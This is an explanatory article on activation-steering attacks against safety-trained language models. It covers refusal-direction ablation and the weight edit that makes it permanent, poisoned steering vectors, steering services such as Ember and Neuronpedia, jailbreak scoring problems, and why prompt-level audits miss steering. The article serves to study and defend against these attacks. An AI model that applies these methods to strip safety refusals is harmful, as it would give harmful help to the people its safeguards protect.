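# Activation-Space Attacks on Large Language Models: How Steering Hidden States Gets Around Safety Training and Prompt-Level Audits

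## What are a model's activations, and what does it mean to steer them?

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it turns the input text into long lists of numbers called activations, then computes the prediction from them. An activation-space attack changes some of those numbers while the model is running, so that a safety-trained model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attack doesn't have to change the prompt or the weights, which are the fixed numbers that training produced. The attacker needs internal access, meaning the ability to read or change the model's activations or weights. Someone with prompt-only access, who can only send text and read replies, cannot carry out such an attack directly.

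These attacks use activation steering, a technique researchers developed to control and study language models. Attackers do the same arithmetic with it as ordinary developers.

### From tokens to activations

Most models in this literature are decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT and Llama families. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a starting list of numbers, in a table. In the Llama-type model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, this list has 4,096 entries, which 32 layers then update in turn.

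Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's list. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then transforms each token's list on its own. Neither part overwrites what it finds: each computes an update and adds it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two lines, leaving out details such as normalisation:

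x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of token i as it enters the layer. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer removes it. This is why steering is possible. If somebody adds a vector to the stream at a middle layer, the later layers process the total, and nothing in the total marks which part came from outside.

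After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the next token comes from this distribution. The software may take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random. It then appends the token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text.

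Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and its activation alone determines the next token. Changing an activation can affect later tokens through attention. It can also change which token the model produces, and that token then becomes part of the input for everything after it. An intervention that replaces an apology with the first words of an answer can therefore redirect the entire reply.

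### Concepts as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. Steering is based on the hope that some of these directions correspond to differences in meaning. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to early word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". The pattern was inconsistent even in those embeddings. GloVe, a well-known set, reached 75% accuracy on analogy questions of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger test.

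The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is probably wrong. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has many supporting cases but is so loose that it is hard to see what would refute it.

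It is reasonable to expect some linearity because much of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so a feature that lies along a straight line passes through with little distortion. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this argument but considers the strong claim almost certainly false. It defends the linear picture as a useful approximation for some concepts.

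How well a concept can be read from a model's activations depends a lot on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Simple linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones in its activations only 62–75% of the time, but they could tell "my piece" from "your piece" 99% of the time. The activations contained the information, but not in the terms people would naturally choose.

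Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for directions without choosing the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, give a standard form:

z = TopK(Wₑᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

The first step scores every dictionary entry against the activation x and keeps only the k highest scores. The second rebuilds the activation from those few entries. Each entry is a column of W_d and gives a direction in activation space, and the dictionary has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Researchers call these directions features and label them by looking at the text that makes them active. A well-known example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned it up,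 the model wrote more about the bridge. Because a label is based only on when a feature is active, artificially adding the feature may have other effects that the label doesn't cover.

### Three operations

Steering became a distinct method in 2023, after earlier work on images and language models. Image researchers had already shifted generated faces along a "smile" direction, and in 2022 other researchers had found steering vectors for language models by running a separate search for each one. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed vectors without a search. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference while the model processed new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued affectionately.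 Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL produced wedding words in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

A single pair of prompts is a noisy basis for a vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. Most of what the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction. This gives the usual recipe for a **steering vector**, a difference of two averages:

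v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

The refusal direction is the same construction with harmful requests on one side and harmless ones on the other.

**Addition** applies the vector. If h is the activation at the chosen layer, then

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it. Coefficients from different papers are not comparable at face value. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference of averages, so a coefficient of 1 means one typical gap between the two groups. Korznikov and colleagues first shrink v to length one and then scale it by the average length of the activations at that layer, so their coefficient of 1 means a push as long as the activation itself.

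**Projecting out** removes something instead. It uses the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. For a unit vector r (a vector of length one), the dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r, and

h′ = h − (r·h)r

leaves an activation with no component along r. The same formula works on a steering vector: v − (r·v)r is the part of v that has nothing to do with r. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, included both addition and projection in their toolkit, alongside a method for reading concepts such as honesty from a dot product. They also set out why the two halves belong together. A score that tracks a concept shows only correlation, while changing the activation and watching the behaviour change is evidence of cause.

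All three papers presented steering as a tool for safety or better control, and Panickssery and colleagues included refusal among their seven test behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the refusal vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. The sycophancy vector was less reliable in the same model. Subtracting it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60. Larger coefficients also degraded the text.

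### What refusal training leaves in place

After its first training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further to follow some instructions and decline others, by showing it example answers and rewarding the replies they prefer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI's traditional goal was for the model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They consider this brittle because it teaches the model when to refuse but little about what makes an answer unsafe. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer earned nothing however helpful it was, while a partial or redirecting answer could still earn something. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this as part of a wider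 move towards safe answers that come with an explanation.

Either way, the training shapes when the model uses an ability, without necessarily removing it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that unsafe capabilities are suppressed rather than erased. If that is right, the model has to compute in its activations, for each request, whether to refuse.

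### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose each of a model's activations had only three numbers. The average activation is (4, 5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction as a unit vector, r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Let the refusal score of an activation be its dot product with r. The harmful average scores 0.6×4 + 0.8×5 = 6.4, and the harmless average scores 1.4. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 4.

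A harmful request produces h = (4, 4, 3). Its score is 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6, so the model refuses. If an attacker adds −2r to h, the score falls by 2 to 3.6, and the model complies even though the prompt hasn't changed.

Now take a vector that somebody built for another purpose, perhaps to make the tone more casual: v = (0, −0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with r is −0.48. Because

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

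a coefficient of 4 moves the score by 4 × (−0.48) = −1.92, to 3.68. The model complies again, and this time nobody was aiming at refusal. Projecting r out of v first gives (0.288, −0.216, 0.8). Added with the same coefficient, this cleaned vector keeps the whole push along the third number and leaves the score at 5.6.

| Intervention | New activation | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4, 3) | 5.6 | refuses |
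| Add −2r | (2.8, 2.4, 3) | 3.6 | complies |
| Add 4v, the tone vector | (4, 1.6, 6.2) | 3.68 | complies |
| Add 4 × (v with r projected out) | (5.152, 3.136, 6.2) | 5.6 | refuses |
| Project r out of h | (0.64, −0.48, 3) | 0 | complies |

Addition and projection behave differently on other requests. Adding −2r lowers every score by 2, so the model would still refuse a request that started at 7. Projecting out r sets every score to zero.

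A real model has no such explicit score or threshold. Later layers transform the activation in non-linear ways, and a refusal is a sequence of likely tokens rather than a binary output. A vector at right angles to r could still disrupt refusal in later layers, which is impossible in the toy model. Still, the toy model is more accurate than one might expect. Arditi and colleagues found that projecting out a single direction largely disabled refusal in 13 open-weight chat models.

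### Counting successes

A jailbreak is any input or intervention that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A judge decides which answers are harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The paper distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy. Researchers usually don't have that ruling for thousands of responses, so they report the judge's results. The paper analyzes prompt attacks, but the distinction applies equally to steering.

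A judge can be a simple text rule, which is free to run and gives the same verdict every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message or a block from the provider. Such a rule wrongly counts an unusually worded refusal as a success, and an answer that apologises and then complies as a failure. Other judges are models, either a classifier trained to recognise harmful text or a general language model with written scoring instructions. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test set with its own trained classifier, lists earlier papers that used string matching, GPT-4, custom classifiers and manual scoring.

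Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight prompt attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests each. They scored the results with a refusal-phrase rule, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3 model that followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is.

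| Attack | Refusal-phrase rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 final Vicuna responses only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone with bad intentions. Neither of the two model-based judges is consistently stricter, since each gives the higher figure for some attacks in the table.

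Changing which language model acts as judge can affect the measured success rate as much as changing the type of judge. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the success rate of an automated prompt attack called I-GCG ranged from 6% with a Qwen model as judge to 88% with a Gemma model. The judging model was also used to guide the attack in those runs, so the gap reflects differences in both the attacks and the scoring.

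Steering makes the text-rule problem worse, because steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, and a rule that looks for apologies counts incoherent text as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) had already found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, and that older scoring methods overstated success compared with human judgement. Steering researchers handle incoherent output in different ways. Arditi and colleagues report two scores, one based on refusal phrases and one from the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. Li and colleagues have their judge sort responses into safe, jailbroken and non-comprehensible. Korznikov and colleagues count incoherent text as safe, and report that a human check confirmed 94% of the responses their judge had labelled harmful.

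It helps when a paper checks its automated judge against human raters, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did with its main judge, Llama Guard 3, and two raters. The judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five errors were safe answers that it labeled harmful. When the model RWKV was steered in a random direction for comparison, the judge's labels gave a success rate of 32.3%, while the human labels gave a much lower one. This error matters because random directions are the baseline against which researchers measure a chosen direction.

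The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K after K attempts. At p = 1%, 90 attempts give about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each with no attack, and counted a request as broken if the response selected from its 100 passed the judge. The share of requests counted as broken was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Trying many steering vectors on one request raises the chance of a success in a similar way, so the success rate averaged over vectors can be very low while the chance that at least one works is high.

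## Who can change a deployed model's activations, and what do ordinary audits check?

Using a steering vector requires a way to add it to a running model, which most people who use language models don't have. An attacker's position determines what they can do to a model's activations, and five positions cover the cases in this literature.

An ordinary user can only send prompts and can't steer the model, but somebody else may have already steered it. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Steering Externalities*. In their setup, the developer chooses a fixed steering vector, and an attacker who can't see or change it rewrites harmful requests until one works.

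A customer of a steering service can also pick a direction and set its strength, while the weights stay on the service's machines. This access is enough for an attack. Korznikov and colleagues note that their attack needs only the ability to steer the model and read its output, without access to weights, token scores or gradients (the derivatives that training uses to adjust a model).

A developer has full internal access to its own model and can steer it. The developer presumably wants the model to stay safe, so the worry is that steering will make it less safe by accident. Xiong and colleagues consider two ordinary motives for steering, getting the model to refuse fewer harmless requests and getting it to answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read.

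A supplier publishes a steering vector, or the example texts for computing one, and other people apply the vector. In Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, the supplier ships the texts, the vector, a recommended coefficient and a certificate that lets users confirm the vector was computed from those texts. A malicious supplier needs access to the internals of a copy of the model, which is easy to get if the weights are public, but doesn't need access to the victim's computer.

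Finally, anyone who downloads an open-weight model has complete control over their own copy. They can read its activations, steer it or retrain it.

### Steering tools in late 2026

llama.cpp is a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. It calls steering vectors "control vectors", and Debian's *llama-server* manual page still listed them among the program's options in August 2026. The options load one or more vector files, scale each one and limit them to a range of layers. Whoever starts the server sets these options, and the people who then send it prompts needn't know. The project also supplies a tool for making the vectors, llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*, and a later release of llama.cpp added control-vector support to the models that still lacked it.

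People share ready-made steering vectors on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. A 2024 collection for creative writing includes vectors that make a story's outlook more negative or its society more chaotic. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found others for the Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5 models, along with two Python libraries, repeng and steering-vectors, that compute and apply such vectors. They describe vector sharing as small compared with the sharing of whole models.

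Commercial services need something faster, and many use vLLM, an open-source engine for serving a model to many people at once. Standard vLLM doesn't let operators alter activations, but a plug-in presented in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does, with a small slowdown. The vector, its coefficient, the layers and the steering method are set in a configuration file outside the weights, and an individual request can override them. Ko and colleagues recommend the plug-in partly as a way to patch a model without taking it offline. Two of its maintainers, Ching-Yun Ko and Pin-Yu Chen, know the risks, since they also co-wrote the *Steering Externalities* paper. Another plug-in, *vLLM Lens*, also accepts steering vectors along with a request. A developer that passes this option on to its customers is running a steering service.

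Some services openly let users change a model's activations. Neuronpedia users can steer with features from the site's catalogue or with vectors they upload, through a web page or an API (an interface for other programs), at up to 240 requests an hour, according to its *Steering* documentation. The methods include addition, projecting out as a special case, and a cap on how far an activation may extend along a vector. Users can steer only models for which the site has enabled live computation. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared computing service for researchers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a scientist writes an intervention with the NNsight software and NDIF runs it on a hosted model. In April 2026, NDIF's *The Fabric* page advertised free access for research.

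Ember, the best-known commercial service for steering a model's activations, has closed. The interpretability company Goodfire launched it as the first hosted API for this purpose, with support for Llama 3.3 70B, and named Rakuten and Apollo Research among its users. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* saying that it had deprecated the API. Aidakhmetov and colleagues still list Ember as a paid service, which is out of date. Goodfire now promotes Silico, a platform for training and debugging models, in *Build AI models the way you write software*, and offers access on request. Some of Ember's features outlasted the API. In October 2026 Neuronpedia still had Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B in its catalogue.

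### What the usual audits inspect

Let θ stand for a model's weights, x for a prompt and y for a reply. The unsteered model gives each reply a probability p(y | x; θ). Adding a vector v at layer ℓ with coefficient α gives a different distribution,

p(y | x; θ, ℓ, v, α)

The steered and unsteered models are certain to agree only when the steering strength, α, is zero. The usual audits collect their evidence at α = 0, so it is unclear how much of that evidence applies at other values of α.

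An audit of the training data might find harmful material or planted examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. Steering changes neither this data nor the weights θ, so the audit gives the same result as before. A checksum, a short code computed from the weight file to show whether anyone has altered it, also stays the same.

An auditor could also read the texts used to build the steering vector. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on texts they had poisoned so that the resulting vectors would suppress refusal. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag anything harmful or suspicious. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts and none of the 448 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those 17 were versions of a single sentence in which a chance word swap looked like a child-safety problem. The harmful effect came from averaging activations across the poisoned texts,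 so it could not be found in any single one.

Testers audit a model before release by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses, and filters scan live prompts and replies after release. Korznikov and colleagues show that a pre-release test can reveal little about how a model behaves when steered. Without steering, their models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. When they steered Llama 3.1-8B in random directions, 4.6% of its replies were harmful. The requests were the same in both conditions, so inspecting the prompts could not have revealed the steering.

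A good enough filter on live replies will catch a harmful answer however the model came to write it. This is the main exception to the claim that ordinary audits can't detect steering, and it covers any service that controls its own output. But filters can miss harmful answers. Before launching Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous or malicious content, filtered inputs and outputs, and required safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features. Korznikov and colleagues then used the API at the default settings to strengthen a feature labelled "brand identity", and Llama 3.1-8B answered two harmful requests. One answer began with a disclaimer, and the other was presented as fiction. A moderator would have had no reason to remove a feature with that label, and the filters let both answers through. These hand-picked examples prove that the safeguards could fail,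 but they give little indication of how often a customer would have received a harmful answer this way.

An audit of the refusal policy examines the developer's rules for which requests the model should decline, and whether the training follows them. Such an audit would cover, for example, OpenAI's move from outright refusals to partial, safe answers. The policy describes how the trained model should behave, but steering can change whether the model follows it without changing the policy itself. Unless the policy also covers who may steer the model and with which vectors, the auditor would find no violation.

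A model can therefore pass all three audits and then behave differently in use, because the system that runs is not the one the auditors examined. Suppose a company finishes its audits on Monday and on Tuesday adds a vector that makes the tone more casual. The training data, weights and policy are unchanged, and Monday's test results remain on file. In the worked example from the previous section, the auditors would have examined a model that refuses, but adding the tone vector would give users one that complies.

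A developer can remedy this fairly easily by repeating the harmful-request tests with the steering switched on. The testers need the complete configuration, including the rule for setting the coefficient. The JSON steering that Xiong and colleagues test has no single coefficient, because the software recalculates it for each token to bring the activation to a target level along the direction. A steering service has a harder problem because its customers choose their vectors after testing, so there is no final configuration to test.

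| Position | Access | Relevant attack | Audit that would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with prompts only | Sends text, reads replies | Prompt jailbreak, which may be easier if the developer's steering has weakened refusal | Harmful-request tests on the model as deployed; filters on live traffic |
| Customer of a steering service | Also chooses a feature or vector and its strength | Steering past refusal, possibly with a harmlessly labelled feature | Filters on live replies; pre-release tests come too early |
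| Developer steering its own product | Full internal access | No deliberate attack; it may weaken refusal by accident | Harmful-request tests repeated with steering on |
| Supplier of vectors or their data | Internal access to its own copy of the model; none to the user's system | A vector that does its stated job and also suppresses refusal | Harmful-request tests with the vector applied; reading the texts misses most of it |
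| Holder of open weights | Full control of a private copy | Steering, projecting out or retraining | None that the original developer can run on that copy |

### Couldn't an attacker just fine-tune the model?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples broke a model's safety training, and even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened it. If an attacker can permanently remove refusal this way, it is fair to ask why steering is a concern.

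For open weights I think the objection is mostly right.

Steering gives the holder of a model's weights no power that retraining wouldn't, and a developer that publishes weights should assume that somebody will remove the refusals somehow. But steering makes this easier. Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vectors from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues used 20 pairs of texts per vector. Neither needed a training run. Goodfire, which was selling the technique, called it "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and contrasted it with the skill, time and money that real fine-tuning takes. It also conceded that steering can't teach a model new facts, but that limit offers little protection if the model already has the dangerous knowledge and only refuses to share it.

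The objection partly applies to customers of a steering service. They never receive the weights, so they can't fine-tune them directly. But Ember ran Llama models, and Neuronpedia's catalogue also consists of open-weight models, so a determined customer could download the same model and retrain it. With the service, they need no hardware of their own and much less expertise, which makes a real difference for a 70-billion-parameter model. The objection wouldn't apply at all to a company that let customers steer a closed model, since they would have no other way to reach its activations.

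It also fails for developer steering, because it assumes that the person who wants to remove the safeguards also has the weights. Here the developer has the weights and wants to keep the safeguards, and the attacker can only send prompts. If the developer's steering vector happens to weaken refusal, the attacker benefits without having changed the model.

A supplier of third-party steering vectors can't affect other people's models by fine-tuning its own copy, so to do harm it has to get them to install something. It could publish a fine-tuned model with a hidden flaw, which may well be the bigger danger today because far more people download models than vectors. The advantage of a poisoned vector is that the victim keeps the original weights, which come from the official source with the right checksum, and so has good reason to trust them.

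Fine-tuning is also usually easier to detect. Retraining all of Llama 3.1-8B produces a new file of about 16 gigabytes with a new checksum, and a new model version gives auditors a reason to run new tests. A steering vector for one layer of the same model is 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, and an operator can apply it to one request and leave it off the next. The difference is smaller for LoRA adapters, which are small files of extra weights produced by a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation. Debian's manual page lists options for loading both adapters and control vectors, and an auditor who checks only the original weight file will miss both.

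## What can a deliberately chosen direction make a model do?

Anyone who can edit a safety-trained chat model's activations can stop most of its refusals by removing one direction from them. Arditi and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly in 2024, and much later work on steering and refusal builds on their experiments. Other researchers have chosen directions that make a model less truthful, change what it infers about its user, or recover information that developers had tried to remove.

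### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful requests from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They had to choose where in the model to average each set's activations before subtracting one average from the other.

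The researchers took the activations just after the request. Chat software wraps every request in a template, and the last few tokens of the template mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. These tokens are identical for every request, so any difference between the activations there must come from information that attention carried over from the request.

Each template token at each layer gives one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on a small, separate set of requests. Removing a good candidate made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model more likely to refuse harmless ones. Removing it also had to leave predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They kept the best candidate for each model and used it in every later experiment.

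Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect, so some effect was expected. The later tests show that the effect is large and that it carries over to requests that weren't used to choose the direction. They don't show that every difference between harmful and harmless activations would work, or that the chosen direction is the best available. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof.

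### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the direction by projecting the direction out of the residual stream at every layer and token. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without the direction, the models refused far fewer and wrote many answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe.

The direction can cause refusals by itself. In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the difference of averages at a single layer made the models start refusing these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga.

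The direction is removed at every layer because later layers could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. It needs to be added at only one layer, since the stream carries the added vector forward.

The removal experiment tests whether a direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition experiment tests whether it is sufficient. Each helps rule out another explanation for the other's result. Removing a direction might stop refusals only because it damages the model so badly that it can't write a sensible reply, but damage wouldn't explain why adding the same direction makes a model refuse to discuss yoga. Adding an irrelevant direction strongly enough might conceivably force out an apology, but removing that direction wouldn't stop refusals. A direction that passes both tests very probably lies on the causal path between a harmful request and a refusal.

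Neither test shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience and make no claim about its meaning. It might represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a distinct refusal direction at the tokens that follow. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

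The tests also do not show that a model has only one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along them had similar effects.

### Writing the removal into the weights

Arditi and colleagues also showed that anyone who holds the weights can get the same result with a one-off edit.

Everything in the residual stream comes either from a token's embedding or from a layer's update. Each attention or MLP part produces its update with a final matrix, W. For a refusal direction r of length one, the edit replaces that matrix with

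W′ = W − r rᵀW

Here rᵀ is r written as a row, so that rᵀ times a vector is the dot product with r. If t is whatever enters the final matrix, the new update has this component along r:

rᵀ(W′t) = rᵀWt − (rᵀr)(rᵀWt) = 0

The two terms cancel because rᵀr is 1. After the same edit to the embeddings and any constant terms the layers add, nothing that enters the stream has a component along r, so the running total doesn't have one either. The edited model therefore computes exactly what the original would with r projected out throughout.

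The edit needs no gradient-based training and no examples of harmful answers. It produces an ordinary model file that runs at normal speed in any software, and other people can download and use it without knowing anything about steering. However, the edit changes the file's checksum, so this version of the attack loses one of steering's advantages over fine-tuning.

Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and scored the responses with that benchmark's own classifier. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

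| Model | Unedited, direct request | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only instructs the model to be a helpful assistant. An edited Llama 2 probably still follows written instructions, including an instruction to be safe. This offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because they can delete the system prompt. However, with the right instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused almost every harmful request even without the refusal direction, so that direction is not always necessary for refusal.

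GCG, a prompt attack that searches for a separate string of characters to append to each request, reached 34.5% on Llama 2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B. The edit, which is the same for all requests, did about as well on Qwen but worse on Llama 2 with its default system prompt.

### The cost to other abilities

An attack is of little use if it ruins the model. Arditi and colleagues compared edited and original models on four standard tests. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), −0.4 to +0.7 on ARC (school science questions), and −0.7 to +1.5 on GSM8K (arithmetic problems). Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

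TruthfulQA is the exception. It consists of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and all five edited models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. The drop could therefore be a side effect of losing refusal. It is small, and the models did almost as well as before on the other three tests. Tests like these wouldn't reveal whether the edit harms longer work, such as a programming task that takes hours.

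### Do newer models work the same way?

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for other models, especially larger proprietary ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats the basic procedure on Llama 3.1-8B and on Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025. Its direction is the average activation over prompts the model refused minus the average over prompts it answered. The paper checks that the direction behaves as expected by adding and removing it on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The results support the original finding, but they cover only two small models, and the checks were preparation for a different experiment.

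A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, so a refusal can arise at many more points. A direction taken from the end of the prompt, as in the Qwen3-8B comparisons, is taken before any of this reasoning is written. Removing that direction at every token might still prevent a refusal, but the 2024 results can't establish this because none of the 13 models reasoned at length before replying.

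### Two earlier attacks

Researchers used steering to attack safety training before anyone had isolated the refusal direction. In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2023) imagined an attacker who can't afford to fine-tune a model but can add a steering vector to it and then offer the modified model to the public. Users would send ordinary prompts and see no sign of tampering.

Each attack vector was the average difference in activations between a safety-trained model and a "teacher", usually a less carefully trained model that gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. The attacks targeted four properties that developers train for: truthfulness, avoidance of toxic language, even treatment of social groups, and refusal of harmful requests. The vectors changed how two 7-billion-parameter models responded to ordinary open-ended prompts as follows.

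| Test and measure | Llama 2 Chat, before → after | Vicuna v1.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 65.5% → 55.3% | 29.4% → 25.2% |
| ToxiGen: refusals | 97.3% → 17.0% | 62.7% → 2.7% |
| ToxiGen: toxic answers | 2.7% → 83.0% | 35.3% → 94.4% |
| BOLD: average sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 0.669 → 0.232 | 0.331 → 0.168 |
| AdvBench: refusals | 75.6% → 48.3% | 81.9% → 1.7% |

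The effect on truthfulness is modest, and it was about the same size in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as in the smallest one. The 83% toxicity figure for Llama 2 adds little information beyond the fall in refusals. Refusals and toxic answers add up to 100% both before and after the attack, which means the classifier labelled every non-refusal as toxic.

Wang and Shu's bias attack was meant to lower the sentiment of the text more for some groups than for others, and it did. In Llama 2, average sentiment fell by 0.79 for passages about Judaism and by 0.59 for passages about Sikhism. But it fell for every religion they tested, so the vector mostly made the model more negative in general, and somewhat more so for some religions than others.

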